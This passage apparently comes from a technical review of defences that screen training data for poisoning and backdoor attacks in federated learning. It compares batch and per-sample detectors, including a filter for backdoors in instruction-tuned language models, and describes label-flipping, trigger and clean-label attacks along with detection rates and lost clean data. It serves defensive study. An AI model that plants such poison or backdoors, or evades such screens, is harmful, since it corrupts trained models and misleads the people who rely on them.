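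Retraining the detector adds examples of newly discovered attacks to its training data. Wang and colleagues describe this as the detector accumulating knowledge about poison. Someone must discover and reproduce a new attack before examples of it can be added. Until clients receive the updated detector, they depend on the new attack resembling one that the old detector was trained on.

### Does it work for attacks it has not seen?

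Wang and colleagues claim that their method isn't specific to any attack or scenario. That is true of the complexity measures, since nobody needs to know the attack to compute them. But the trained detector depends on the attacks in its examples, because it learns from them which values indicate poison.

Diva offers some evidence that the learning transfers. It uses complexity measures to predict how accurate a classifier trained on the suspect dataset would be on clean test data, then compares this prediction with the classifier's apparent accuracy on the suspect data. A successful label-flipping attack lowers accuracy on clean data but leaves the apparent accuracy high, so a large gap indicates poison. Random label noise lowers both at a similar rate.

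Chang and colleagues trained the predictor on Falfa and random noise, then tested it on ten real datasets, each time leaving the dataset under test out of training. The predictor's typical error was 12 percentage points on Falfa, 12 on an unseen label-flipping attack called ALFA, and 11 on an unseen attack called PoisSVM, which inserts new samples. Diva distinguished clean from poisoned datasets about equally well for Falfa and ALFA, but less well for PoisSVM. Chang and colleagues attribute this partly to PoisSVM being a weak attack, since it failed to reduce accuracy on half the datasets.

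This is encouraging for label flipping, but the accuracy predictions may not be accurate enough. Chang and colleagues suggest, as an example, a threshold gap of 4.5 percentage points for a classifier that appears 90% accurate. A typical prediction error of 12 points would be much larger than that gap. For their experiments on artificial data, they chose a threshold that let 98% of clean datasets pass. Diva was also better at detecting high poisoning rates than low ones, and it has to train a classifier on the suspect data.

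Chang and colleagues saw several complexity measures shift when ALFA poisoned only 5% of a dataset. One poisoned sample in a batch of 20 is also 5%, but chance variation affects these measures much more in 20 samples than in the hundreds or thousands of a full dataset.

Clean-label poisoning is harder for any detector of this kind to catch. Suppose an attacker moves the sample at 7 in the clean toy batch to 7.5 and leaves its label alone. F1 rises from 0.106 to 0.115, and N1, N3 and L2 don't change at all. Retraining the detector on examples of the attack won't help much if the attack barely changes the measures. Measures computed on a network's internal features might change more than measures computed on the raw inputs, because some clean-label attacks manipulate those features.

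Backdoor poison with changed labels may be easier to detect if a batch contains only one triggered image. That image still resembles its original class, so its new label differs from its neighbours' labels. If a batch contains several triggered images, they may be one another's nearest neighbours and share the attacker's label. N3 would then rise very little, as it did when the attacker flipped adjacent samples. None of Chang and colleagues' experiments involved backdoors, and they say they need further tests to confirm that Diva works on poisoning in general.

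The variety of clean data casts doubt on the claim that the method suits any scenario. Ho found that real problems varied widely on almost every complexity scale. A clean batch of similar bird species could easily look harder than a poisoned batch of cats and trucks. In federated learning, where data often differs from client to client, a threshold that suits one client may flag most of another's batches.

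Chang and colleagues ran into this problem with Diva. On artificial datasets, a threshold chosen for problems of normal difficulty was too high for hard problems and too low for easy ones. When they kept the threshold fixed and added random label noise to clean datasets, false alarms increased. A client with careless but honest labellers would also cause more false alarms, although mislabelled data may be worth the extra checking anyway.

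A client could reduce the problem by comparing each batch with the rest of its own batches instead of using one threshold for all clients. Random grouping suits this comparison, but the comparison would fail if most of the batches contained poison. It also requires enough batches to estimate what is normal for that client.

### Comparing new data with a source that was once clean

Some clients have a batch of data they know is clean and want to check whether later data from the same source is still safe. For instance, a hospital might have checked its first year of records by hand. Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025), in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, designed the Conformal Separability Test for this situation. The test needs trusted data from the source, unlike the complexity detector, but it doesn't need examples of poison.

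The test builds on conformal prediction, a statistical method for finding which labels are plausible for a sample. The client first chooses a score for how badly a sample and a proposed label fit a reference dataset. For sample x with label y and a reference dataset of n samples, the p-value is

p(x, y) = (number of samples that fit no better than (x, y)) / (n + 1)

where the count includes (x, y) itself. A low p-value means that the label would be unusual for that sample.

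The client calculates two p-values for every possible label, one with the known-clean data as the reference and one with the suspect data. It keeps the lower p-value for each label, then takes the highest of these. If that value is no greater than a chosen threshold ε, no label is plausible under both datasets, and the client flags the sample.

Suppose a stop sign carries an attacker's sticker. With the clean data, "stop" has a p-value of 0.60 and "speed limit" has 0.01. With the suspect data, "stop" has 0.02 and "speed limit" has 0.70. The lower value is 0.02 for "stop" and 0.01 for "speed limit". The result is the larger of these, 0.02, which is below ε = 0.05, so the client flags the sign. For an ordinary stop sign, "stop" might have 0.60 with the clean data and 0.55 with the suspect data, so the result would be at least 0.55 and the sign would pass.

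The main statistical assumption is exchangeability, which means that reordering the samples wouldn't change the dataset's probability. If both datasets are clean and exchangeable, and independent of each other, the chance of flagging a new clean sample from the same source is at most 1 − (1 − ε)², or 9.75% for ε = 0.05.

In practice, the suspect dataset may contain most of the clean one, so the two aren't independent. The correct label's p-value is at or below ε at most 5% of the time for each dataset, so even without independence, the two together can cause a false alarm at most 10% of the time.

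The guarantee that the test catches poison depends on how Esfandiari and colleagues define an effective attack. The attacker's label must be implausible with clean data and the only plausible label with poisoned data. No label is then plausible with both datasets, so detection follows almost directly from the definition. The guarantee is still valuable because it holds however much computing power the attacker has. But it doesn't cover an attack that leaves both the right label and the attacker's label plausible. It also applies at a threshold that depends on the attack, which the client doesn't know in advance.

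Esfandiari and colleagues tested the method on small colour images from CIFAR-10 and on German traffic signs, using a small patch as the trigger. They trained one network on clean data and another on poisoned data, then tested 500 clean and 500 triggered images that neither network had seen. The table gives their results for ε = 0.05.

| Images | Stated poisoning rate | Attack success | Triggered images missed | Clean images flagged |
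|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.002% | 69.0% | 48.0% | 0.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.01% | 97.6% | 6.4% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 100% | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| Traffic signs | 0.01% | 87.8% | 27.5% | 0.16% |
| Traffic signs | 1% | 99.98% | 1.7% | 0.0% |

The test performed worst when the attack only partly worked, as expected from the definition of effectiveness. False alarms stayed far below the theoretical limit. The stated poisoning rates understate how many different images were poisoned, because Esfandiari and colleagues chose new random images in every pass through the training data. A rate of 0.01% means five of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images per pass, but up to 1,000 different images over 200 passes. An attacker who poisons a fixed dataset once would have to alter more of it to show the model as many different poisoned images.

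Witches' Brew, a clean-label attack aimed at one chosen target image, succeeded in 35% of 100 trials. With ε = 0.15, the test missed 9% of the attacks and had a false positive rate of 3%. The target image is not in the poisoned training data, so a client that screens only its training data may have no target image to test.

The test also takes a lot of computation for a batch stage, because the score in these experiments comes from a trained network. The client has to train on the suspect data before it can calculate the second set of p-values, and training a separate network for every small batch would defeat the purpose of the screen. The method seems better suited to occasional checks on a data source. A client could train on a few months of new data and see whether the share of flagged samples is higher than false alarms can explain.

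Such a check can't by itself tell an attack from an innocent change. If the hospital buys a new scanner or starts treating a different group of patients, new records may not be exchangeable with the old ones, in which case the limit on false alarms no longer applies. The hospital would then need a new set of records it knows are clean. Esfandiari and colleagues leave open how large it must be.

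## Examining single samples in flagged batches

Most samples in a flagged batch are usually clean. In the running example, with 1% poison in random batches of 20, about 1 in 18 samples in the flagged batches is poison. The sample stage has to find the poisoned samples without discarding the clean ones.

Several existing filters could examine single samples in a flagged batch. Each was built and tested as a stand-alone filter for a whole dataset, so the claim that it could serve as the second stage of a screen is an inference from how it works. The filters differ mainly in what they compare a sample with: its nearest neighbours, the rest of its class, data on other clients, or a few examples that an expert has checked.

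### Comparing a sample with its neighbours

*Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2018) proposes one of the simplest tests. For each training sample, the client finds the k most similar samples and the most common label among them. If the share of those k samples with that label is at least η, a threshold between 0.5 and 1, the client gives the training sample that label. Otherwise it leaves the sample's label unchanged.

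In the toy batch from the previous section, class A has the values 1, 2, 4, 5 and 7, class B has 13, 15, 16, 18 and 19, and the attacker has flipped the labels at 4 and 16. The client uses k = 3 and η = 0.6. The sample at 4 is now labelled B. Its two nearest neighbours are 5 and 2, and 1 and 7 tie for third. All four belong to A, so the client changes the label back to A. The same rule corrects the sample at 16 and leaves the other eight labels unchanged.

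The rule does much worse if the attacker flips the labels of the neighbouring samples at 15 and 16. It corrects both, but it also wrongly changes 13, 18 and 19, because two of the three neighbours of each are now mislabelled. The number of wrong labels in the batch rises from two to three. Raising η to 0.7 would prevent these mistakes but also leave both flipped labels in place.

Paudice and colleagues expected attackers to flip labels far from the boundary between the classes, where a flip does the most damage and the flipped label differs most clearly from those of neighbouring samples. They trained a linear classifier on 100 samples from each of three datasets (breast cancer, spam, and handwritten ones and sevens). Their simulated attacker knew everything about the training and chose the most damaging flips one at a time. Flipping 20% of the labels multiplied the error by 2.8 for breast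 cancer, 4.5 for spam and 6.0 for the digits. With relabelling, the error was close to its level on clean data on all three.

They chose k using 100 further samples that the attacker couldn't tamper with, and not every client will have such samples. Larger values of k worked better against heavy poisoning, and smaller ones were slightly better when there was little or none. With no attack, the filter made the classifier slightly worse. They left poisoned samples that work together, like the adjacent flips in the toy batch, to future research.

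### Looking for a second cluster in each class

FL-PBM, the image filter by Wehbi and colleagues, targets backdoors. The client runs it on one class at a time, in this order:

1. It adds a harmless mark, or benign trigger, to every image in the class. This is meant to provide a common baseline and make poisoned images easier to separate.
2. It applies principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the images vary most, and describes each image by its position along the first two.
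3. It fits a Gaussian mixture, which treats the points as two overlapping bell-shaped clouds, and assigns each image to the likelier cloud. The larger cluster counts as clean and the smaller one as suspect.
4. It checks that the clusters are far enough apart, then takes the harmless marks off again.
5. It discards the suspect cluster and blurs parts of the remaining images that lie closest to it.

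The fourth step checks the clusters with the silhouette score, which compares an image's average distance from its own cluster with its average distance from the other cluster. The client accepts the clusters only if the mean score is above 0.9, so an image must typically be more than ten times as far from the other cluster as from its own. Presumably a class that fails this check goes into training unfiltered.

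The client analyses the pixels of the discarded images to find the regions where they vary together most strongly, since a shared trigger should appear there. It blurs only those regions, and blurs them more strongly in images closer to the discarded cluster.

It isn't obvious why a small trigger would determine how the images cluster, since photographs of the same traffic sign also differ in brightness and angle, and these differences could easily outweigh a mark in one corner. The benign trigger may help, but the experiments don't measure its contribution separately.

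Wehbi and colleagues tested FL-PBM on the ten largest classes of a German and a Belgian traffic-sign dataset. The trigger was a half-transparent triangle with 5-pixel sides in the corner of the image. In every round, 30% of the chosen clients were malicious, and each poisoned between 30% and 70% of the images in a source class. The table gives the results after 200 rounds, except where noted.

| Signs and split between clients | Attack | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
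|---|---|---|---|
| German, even | One trigger | Above 93% | About 5% |
| German, even | Several triggers | Above 93% | Below 5% |
| German, uneven | One trigger | About 90% | About 0% |
| German, uneven | Several triggers | Above 86% | Near 0% |
| Belgian, even | One trigger | Above 97% (round 100) | About 0% |
| Belgian, even | Several triggers | Above 96% | Near 0% |
| Belgian, uneven | One trigger | 89% | 0% |
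| Belgian, uneven | Several triggers | About 86% | Near 0% |

Without a defence, attack success often stayed between 90% and 100%. The team also compared FL-PBM with two other defences, RDFL and LPSF. RDFL compares the clients' models, removes suspicious ones and adds noise. The paper describes LPSF inconsistently, first as pruning weak connections in the network and elsewhere as filtering client updates. On evenly split German signs with one trigger, attack success after 100 rounds was about 60% with LPSF, 20% with RDFL and under 10% with FL-PBM. Neither RDFL nor LPSF examines data before training, so we can't tell from these results whether FL-PBM is better than other data filters.

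Even at a poisoning rate of 70%, poisoned images can be a minority of the target class, so a filter that trusts the larger cluster can still work. The attacker moves the poisoned images there from another class, and the target class has clean images of its own. With 150 images per class, as in the even split of German signs, relabelling 70% of one class adds 105 poisoned images to 150 clean ones, which makes the target class 41% poison. In the uneven split, a client could have 200 images in the source class and only 100 in the target class, and poison would then be the majority. The results don't show how the filter did on such clients.

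Wehbi and colleagues don't report running times. The filter is probably fast on clients as small as theirs, which held at most about 1,500 images each, but a client with far more data would need to measure the running time.

### Correcting one client's clusters with data from others

ProtegoFed, the text filter by Zhao and colleagues, is for instruction tuning, which trains a language model on pairs of questions and answers. It lets clients share a summary of their data, which helps those with too little data or too much poison to form reliable clusters alone.

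Before the first round, each client computes the gradient for each sample, meaning the direction and size of the change the sample would make to the model's parameters. It does this for only 16,384 parameters, from a small add-on to the model's last layer. It then converts each gradient into frequencies with the discrete cosine transform, which is also used to compress images. Zhao and colleagues chose frequencies because a backdoor leads many different inputs to the same output, and earlier research found that networks learn such a pattern mostly at low frequencies.

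The client reduces the result to two dimensions, clusters the samples with two different algorithms, and keeps the clustering with the higher silhouette score. If one score is below 0.2 and the other below 0.4, it treats all its data as clean. Otherwise it averages the original frequency values of the samples in the largest cluster and sends this centroid to the server.

The server clusters the centroids from all the clients, averages the largest group and sends this average back as a global centroid. Each client adds the global centroid to its own data as one more sample and clusters everything again. The client treats the cluster that contains the global centroid as clean, whatever its size, and removes the rest.

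With data split evenly and 10% of it poisoned, ProtegoFed caught 92% to 100% of the poison in 16 combinations of dataset and attack, and attack success was zero in all of them. On data with no poison, the filter lowered the model's accuracy by less than one percentage point on all four datasets.

In one dataset, gradients from the last layer revealed all the poison, while those from the first layer revealed only 28%. The silhouette thresholds mostly prevented false alarms. In one uneven split, removing them lowered the average F1 score from 84.4% to 69.6%, but sensitivity fell by only about one point.

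The global centroid helps only if clean data forms the largest group of centroids. In the test where six of the ten clients held 70% poison, those six were split evenly between two attackers with different triggers and outputs, so the four mostly clean clients could outnumber each attacker's three. If all six had held the same poison, the global centroid would probably have been poisoned too. Zhao and colleagues report that the filter fails when poison dominates on every client.

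### Comparing samples with verified examples

*SAGE* describes a filter that doesn't require most of the data to be clean. It does need a small set of expert-checked samples, including at least a few confirmed poisons. The default set for CIFAR-10 has 22 images, with two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones.

The filter uses a network pretrained on a different image collection, CIFAR-100, to place similar images close together. The network turns each image into a list of 256 numbers. The filter then measures the cosine similarity s between the suspect image and each verified image, which is 1 when their lists point in the same direction. Each verified image gets a weight of e^(τs), where τ controls how much the closest matches dominate. The suspect's score is the poisoned images' share of the total weight, and the client removes the suspect if its score is at least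 0.5.

For example, suppose τ is 10 and an image has a similarity of 0.9 with both verified poisons and 0.5 with all 20 clean images. The poisons have a combined weight of 2e⁹, or about 16,200, and the clean images have 20e⁵, or about 2,970. The score is 0.85, so the client removes the image. If the similarity with the poisons were 0.7, the score would be 0.42 and the image would stay. Because there are only two poisons, the image has to be much more similar to them than to the clean images to be removed.

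The SAGE team tested a filter against clean-label attacks. Against three attacks without triggers, the filter found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images on average in every setting. It removed 769 to 995 images in total, of which 35% to 51% were clean. It was less effective against backdoors, reducing attack success from 91% to 13% for one attack but only from 94% to 46% for another. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it found about half of the poison.

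Applying the filter to 50,000 images took four minutes on a graphics card, or about 5 milliseconds per image. Training the network took another half hour but only had to be done once. The expert's time probably matters more than the computing time. At a poisoning rate of 1%, someone checking random samples would need to examine about 200 to find two poisons. In the flagged batches of the running example, about 36 would be enough.

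But a batch stage that uses complexity measures would be a poor match for SAGE. Those measures barely respond to clean-label poison, so most of the poison that SAGE is good at finding would never reach it.

### When the clean examples are not all clean

Many other defences compare suspect data with a reference set that they assume is entirely clean. *SAGE* cites a finding that five such defences collapsed when less than 1% of the reference set was poison. The finding comes from Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *META-SIFT*, whose summary makes the same claim. Their detailed results are more varied:

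| Defence | Purpose | Poison in the reference set | Measure | Clean set | Contaminated set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency Detector | Find poisoned samples | 1 in 100 | Poison caught | 99.95% | 3.11% |
| MNTD | Find models with backdoors | 10 in 1,000 | Ranking quality (guessing gives 50%) | 99.92% | 62.78% |
| I-BAU | Remove a backdoor | 8 in 1,000 | Attack success | 12.58% | 81.82% |
| Neural Cleanse | Remove a backdoor | 30 in 1,000 | Attack success | 18.83% | 62.67% |
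| MW-Net | Train despite wrong labels | 20 in 100 | Model accuracy | 91.18% | 81.84% |

Only I-BAU had less than 1% poison in its reference set. MW-Net had 20%, and its accuracy was still well above the 70% of a model trained without MW-Net. A single poisoned image was enough to make the Frequency Detector useless. This result matters most here because the detector is the only one of the five methods that detects individual poisoned samples.

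A reference set drawn from passed batches may itself contain poisoned samples. Suppose a client screens batches of 20 with the nearest-neighbour test from the previous section, which flags 23% of batches with one flipped label and 69% of those with two. In the running example, about 70 of the 100 poisoned samples would remain in passed batches and make up roughly 0.75% of the data there. A random reference set of 100 samples from those batches would contain at least one poisoned sample about 53% of the time.

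Checking the reference set by hand helps against some attacks. Zeng and colleagues found that people were good at recognising poison with changed labels, though they missed some. Human checkers did little better than random selection when only the image had changed. Zeng and colleagues therefore built Meta-Sift, which looks for a way to split the data so that a model trained on one part does badly on the other. They report that it selected entirely clean reference sets under a wide range of attacks, but it has to train on the suspect data to find the split.

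SAGE can tolerate some mistakes in its verified set. Suppose the expert wrongly marked one poisoned image as clean, and a suspect is equally similar to that image and the two confirmed poisons. If the other clean images have negligible weight, the suspect's score is two-thirds, which is still high enough to remove it. With two such mistakes, the score would be just under half and the suspect would pass.

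### Tests that train on the suspect data first

The nearest-neighbour rule, FL-PBM, ProtegoFed and SAGE can all judge a sample before the client trains on it. In *SCRUB-FL* (Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues, 2026), the client instead starts each round by training on all its data, including any poison, and then uses the trained model's internal values to find suspects. It flags a sample if the sample stands out along the direction in which its class varies most, or if Activation Clustering places it in the smaller of two clusters in its class.

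The client keeps the suspects and trains a small generator, a network that produces artificial images resembling them. It sends the generator to the server with its model update, and the server averages the generators from all the clients. After the last round, the server uses the averaged generator to produce 1,000 artificial suspects and continues training the global model until the model gives every class about the same probability on these images. In this process, called machine unlearning, the server simultaneously trains the model on 500 clean images with correct labels so that it doesn't forget its real task.

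Averaged over three kinds of backdoor and 20% to 40% malicious clients, SCRUB-FL reduced attack success on CIFAR-10 from 98.4% to 4.0% and accuracy from 81.7% to 77.9%. On German traffic signs, attack success fell from 99.1% to 3.9% and accuracy from 96.2% to 91.2%. The 500 clean images came from the test set, so a small part of the data used to measure accuracy was also used in training the final model.

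SCRUB-FL's detection step would make a poor filter. It splits each class into two clusters and treats the smaller one as suspect, so it flags samples in every class, even on honest clients. This does little harm when the flagged samples are only used to train a generator, but a client that removed them could lose almost half of a clean class. SCRUB-FL also repeats the detection and the generator's training in every round, whereas a screen can check a fixed dataset once.

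In *SCRUB-FL*, Wehbi and colleagues argue that filtering before training is static, depends on knowing the attack patterns, and fails against attacks that change between rounds. But FL-PBM, a filter that several of them had published three months earlier, doesn't need examples of an attack, and a client can run it again when new data arrives. Their comparison didn't include FL-PBM, so it doesn't show which approach works better.

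### What changes when the test sees only flagged batches

The batch stage concentrates the poison, which can cause any test that assumes most of the data is clean to fail. Suppose all 100 poisoned samples in the running example have the same label, so the affected class has 900 clean samples and is 10% poison. Suppose also that the client groups its data at random and, for simplicity, that the batch test makes no mistakes.

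With batches of 20, the flagged batches contain all 100 poisoned samples and about 156 clean samples from the affected class, so poison makes up 39% of the flagged samples in that class. With batches of 10, they contain only about 78 of the clean samples, and the poisoned share rises to 56%. If the client ran FL-PBM on these samples alone and it separated clean from poisoned images perfectly, the filter would discard the clean images and keep the poisoned ones.

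Forming batches within each class would avoid this, because every flagged batch from the affected class would also contain clean samples with the same label. With batches of 10, about 15% of the flagged samples in that class would be poison. But the complexity measures need at least two classes in a batch, so this would require a different batch test.

Clustered poison causes a more extreme problem. If all 100 poisoned samples arrive together and fill five batches of 20, the flagged data contains no clean samples. A clustering filter would then either split the poison in two and keep the larger part, or find no clear clusters and keep everything.

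The simplest remedy is to add samples from passed batches before clustering. In the random batches of 10, adding 100 samples from each class would lower the share of poison in the affected class from 56% to about 36%. It would also roughly double the number of samples in the second stage, from about 956 to 1,956. The added samples only need to restore a clean majority, so a little missed poison among them would do far less harm than in a reference set for the Frequency Detector.

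The nearest-neighbour rule needs a similar change. If the client searches for neighbours only within flagged batches, more of those neighbours will be poisoned, and the rule may make the same mistakes as in the toy batch with adjacent flips. The client should instead compare each flagged sample with the whole dataset. For 956 flagged samples out of 10,000, this takes about 9 million distance calculations, compared with 50 million for checking every sample.

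If ProtegoFed's clients computed their centroids only from flagged batches, clients with no flagged data would have nothing to send to the server. The server would then lose the centroids most useful for finding the clean group. Each client could instead compute its first centroid from a random selection of all its data, and use the global centroid to judge only the flagged samples.

SAGE is easiest to place behind a batch stage because it scores each sample independently, so the share of poison in the batch doesn't affect its scores. But SAGE takes only 5 milliseconds per image, so skipping most of the samples wouldn't save much time on similar hardware. Skipping samples could save more time with ProtegoFed, which runs a language model forwards and backwards for every sample, but the client would need a batch test that works on text.

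### Removing, relabelling and blurring

Removing a suspect sample works against every kind of poison, since a sample that isn't in the training data can't affect the model. But the client also loses any clean sample it removes by mistake.

Relabelling keeps the sample and works best on flipped labels. It could also help against backdoors with changed labels. If the client restores the correct label on an image of a stop sign with the attacker's sticker, training on the image teaches the model to ignore the sticker. Relabelling is useless at best against clean-label poison, because the label was already right.

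The nearest-neighbour rule also changes some correct labels, mainly where classes overlap. Paudice and colleagues expected these mistakes to affect both classes about equally and so do little harm. An equal effect seems less likely when one class is much rarer, because most of a rare sample's neighbours will often belong to the common class.

Blurring is a compromise for images the client isn't sure about. If FL-PBM has kept a poisoned image by mistake, blurring may hide the trigger, but the label is still wrong, so at best the client has turned a backdoor sample into an ordinary labelling error. Blurring also does little against a trigger that covers the whole image or consists of large shapes.

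Text has no direct equivalent of blurring, but a filter can delete suspicious words. ONION, which Zhao and colleagues compared with ProtegoFed, does this. In one test on a question-answering dataset, it reduced the model's accuracy from 46.4% to 9.8%, while attack success fell only from 98.1% to 95.3%. Removing whole samples would have been safer, because ONION deleted many of the words that gave the questions their meaning.

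A client can also set suspect samples aside instead of deleting them. An expert could then examine a few, especially if the suspected attack changes labels, because people are good at spotting wrong labels. The client could add any confirmed poisons to a verified set like the one SAGE uses and return the clean samples to its training data.

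## Counting the clean data that is thrown away

A two-stage screen discards a clean sample only if the batch test flags its batch and the sample test then flags the sample. Most clean data never reaches the sample test, so the screen keeps it. But the client also removes a poisoned sample only if both tests flag it, so the screen misses more poison than the sample test would alone.

### Combining the errors of the two stages

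Let s_B be the chance that the batch test flags a batch containing poison, and s_S the chance that the sample test flags a poisoned sample. Let f_B and f_S be the false positive rates of the two tests. The screen catches a poisoned sample with probability

s_B s_S

For a clean sample, the result depends on the other b − 1 samples in its batch. They are all clean with probability (1 − p)^(b−1), and the batch test then flags the batch only by mistake. Otherwise the batch contains poison, and the test flags it with probability s_B. The client therefore loses a clean sample with probability

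f_S { s_B [1 − (1 − p)^(b−1)] + f_B (1 − p)^(b−1) }

*Group Testing for SARS-CoV-2 Allows for Up to 10-Fold Efficiency Increase* (Verdun, Fuchs and colleagues, 2021) gives equivalent formulas for Covid-19 screening, where both stages use the same laboratory test. If that test detects 90% of infections, the two stages together detect 81%.

In the running example, with scattered poison and batches of 20, suppose the batch test has a sensitivity of 95%, the sample test has a sensitivity of 90%, and both have a false positive rate of 5%. The batch stage flags about 107 of the 500 batches and sends about 2,140 samples to the second stage. These are 95 of the 100 poisoned samples and about 2,040 clean ones. The sample stage then flags about 86 of the poisoned samples and 102 of the clean ones.

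The table compares this with running the sample test on everything, and with discarding flagged batches whole.

| Method | Batch tests | Sample tests | Poison caught (of 100) | Clean samples lost (of 9,900) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both stages | 500 | 2,140 | 86 | 102 | 46% |
| Sample test alone | 0 | 10,000 | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Discard flagged batches whole | 500 | 0 | 95 | 2,040 | 4% |

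Discarding whole batches catches the most poison and takes the least work, but the client loses a fifth of its clean data. Adding the sample stage recovers 95% of those clean samples but also lets about nine or ten poisoned ones back in.

The comparison with the sample test alone is slightly unfair, because a client using only that test could choose a stricter threshold. If the scores of clean and poisoned samples follow two bell curves of equal width, a client that raised the threshold until the sample test caught 86 poisoned samples would still lose roughly 300 clean ones. So the batch stage adds information here, provided the two tests' errors are independent.

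About four in five of the clean samples in the second stage are there because they share a batch with real poison, not because of a false alarm. A batch test with no false alarms would therefore reduce the loss only from 102 clean samples to about 82. Halving the batch size would reduce it to about 63, if the tests stayed equally accurate.

The benefit is largest for clients with no poison. A clean client with 10,000 samples would lose about 25, compared with 500 under the sample test alone. At a poisoning rate of 10%, most batches contain poison, so the benefit is much smaller, and the client loses 4.1% of its clean data instead of 5%.

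### How realistic the error rates are

A batch sensitivity of 95% is a generous assumption. The nearest-neighbour test described earlier flagged only 23% of 20-sample batches with one flipped label. With that test in the first stage, the screen would catch fewer than 30 of the 100 poisoned samples and throw away about 40 clean ones.

A single figure for batch sensitivity is also a simplification. *Correlation Improves Group Testing* (Wan, Zhang and Frazier, 2021) models pooled tests whose sensitivity depends on how many positive samples are in the pool. *Is Group Testing Ready for Prime-Time in Disease Identification?* (Haber, Malinovsky and Albert, 2020) calls it highly questionable to assume that error rates are known in advance or stay the same as groups grow. A client screening for an unknown attack has much less basis for estimating these rates than a medical laboratory, which can measure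 the accuracy of its standard tests.

The figures for the sample test are favourable too. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) tried an outlier filter against its own clean-label attack on CIFAR-10. When the filter removed 500 images, 248 were poisoned and 252 were clean. Its precision was about 50% only because poison was so common among the images it examined. Removing 500 at random would have caught 200 poisoned images.

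Published losses of clean data vary widely. *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (2022) reports a method that generally removed less than 0.2% of the clean data. It also cites an average loss of 4.3% for Deep k-NN, a nearest-neighbour filter, against one clean-label attack. The first method has an advantage over a screen before training because it starts from a particular input that the attacker wants the model to misclassify and looks for the training samples most responsible.

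### When both tests make the same mistake

The formulas assume that the two tests err independently. This means that if we already know whether a sample is poison and whether its batch contains any, the batch test's result doesn't help us predict the sample test's result.

This is doubtful if both tests respond to the same property. For example, a client might judge batches by nearest-neighbour error and samples by the nearest-neighbour rule. A clean but unusual sample, such as a photograph of a bird at night, could then help push its batch over the threshold and fail the second test for the same reason.

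*A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) includes a medical example in which patients took the same stool test for bowel cancer twice. Of the 1,299 people without cancer, 129 tested positive the first time and 111 the second. If the errors had been independent, about 11 people would have tested positive both times, but 63 did. Two different poison tests would probably agree less often than one test repeated, but a client can't assume that their errors are independent.

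In the running example, the batch test wrongly flags about 20 clean batches, and the sample test then flags an average of one sample in each. If the batch test had flagged these batches because each contained four odd-looking samples, and the sample test then flagged all four, the total number of clean samples discarded would rise from 102 to about 164.

*Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, which evaluates tests for a disease of sheep, corrects for dependence by adding a covariance term to each product of error rates. A client is unlikely to know these terms, but it can calculate the range of possible results. Two tests that catch 95% and 90% of the poison must together catch between 85% and 90% of it, however they are related. The number of clean samples lost could be anywhere from zero to 495. Dependence between the tests therefore affects the loss of clean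 data far more than the detection of poison.

### Why the average loss misleads

Losing 102 of 9,900 clean samples is probably harmless if the losses are spread evenly across groups. They may not be, because a filter that flags unusual samples will tend to remove clean samples from small groups, which are also unusual.

*Like Oil and Water* (Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests this on two image collections. Waterbirds has 4,795 training images of land birds and water birds against backgrounds of land or water. Only 1.2% show water birds on land. CelebA has 162,770 photographs of faces, which the model has to classify as blond or not blond, and blond men make up 0.9%. The main tests of the defence used a random tenth of CelebA.

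They tried three attacks:

- In the backdoor attack, they added a white square to images and gave them the wrong label. These made up 1% of the training data.
- In the subpopulation attack, they flipped labels to damage accuracy on one chosen group, with 2% poison.
- The third was the clean-label attack from *Witches' Brew*, with 1% poison and five target images.

The defence was EPIc, which Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) introduced in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*. Like ProtegoFed, it examines each sample's gradient. Early in training, the gradients of effective poison move away from those of the rest of their class and also differ from one another, so EPIc repeatedly drops the most isolated samples. Because it does this during training, EPIc is not a screen in the sense used here. The results apply to a screen only as far as its tests also treat unusual samples as suspect.

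EPIc removed the smallest group, water birds on land or blond men depending on the dataset, at about the same rate as the poison. By the time it had removed most of the poison, it had also removed most of that group. It removed far fewer samples from the large groups. The removal rate for land birds on water, which make up 3.8% of Waterbirds, fell in between.

To measure the damage, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues compared EPIc as designed with a version modified to keep all the under-represented samples. The table gives accuracy on the group where the model was least accurate, then overall accuracy.

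| Data and attack | Worst group, minority spared | Worst group, EPIc as designed | Overall, minority spared | Overall, EPIc as designed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, backdoor | 59.0% | 55.8% | 95.5% | 95.0% |
| Waterbirds, subpopulation | 59.1% | 55.3% | 94.6% | 94.2% |
| Waterbirds, clean-label | 50.2% | 43.5% | 95.8% | 94.6% |
| CelebA (a tenth), backdoor | 54.8% | 40.5% | 93.9% | 94.0% |

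On CelebA, accuracy on the worst group was 14 percentage points lower when EPIc could remove minority samples. Overall accuracy was slightly higher, so checking it alone would not have revealed the harm.

The size of the effect is less certain. Each figure is an average of three runs, and the Waterbirds differences are mostly within the variation between runs. On CelebA, the gap shrank from 9 points with a fifth of the images to 4 with half and 2 with all of them. Removing minority samples also isn't the only reason these groups did badly, since ordinary training on the full dataset with no defence scored between 41% and 47% on the worst group under the subpopulation attack.

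The shrinking gap is a concern for federated learning, where many clients hold far less data than a tenth of CelebA. But it comes from one attack on one dataset, so it is only weak evidence that small datasets fare worse.

### A theorem about rare groups and poison

*Like Oil and Water* also presents what it calls an impossibility result for methods that try to help minorities by finding samples with a high loss, meaning samples that the model gets badly wrong. These methods assume that such samples come from under-represented groups.

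The theorem covers a problem with two classes and one other attribute that takes two values, such as the background in Waterbirds. The attacker makes poison by flipping the labels of samples from one group without changing the inputs. One group must have a higher average confidence than any other, where confidence is the probability the model gives to a sample's correct label. That average must also exceed the average probability the model gives to the wrong label for poison made from any group.

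Suppose the model gives the correct label an average probability of 95% in the easiest group. If the attacker flips labels in that group, the model gives the flipped labels an average of 5%. Correct labels in a hard minority group might average 30%. The first step of the proof shows that, under the assumptions, poison made from the easiest group always gets a lower average probability than any clean group.

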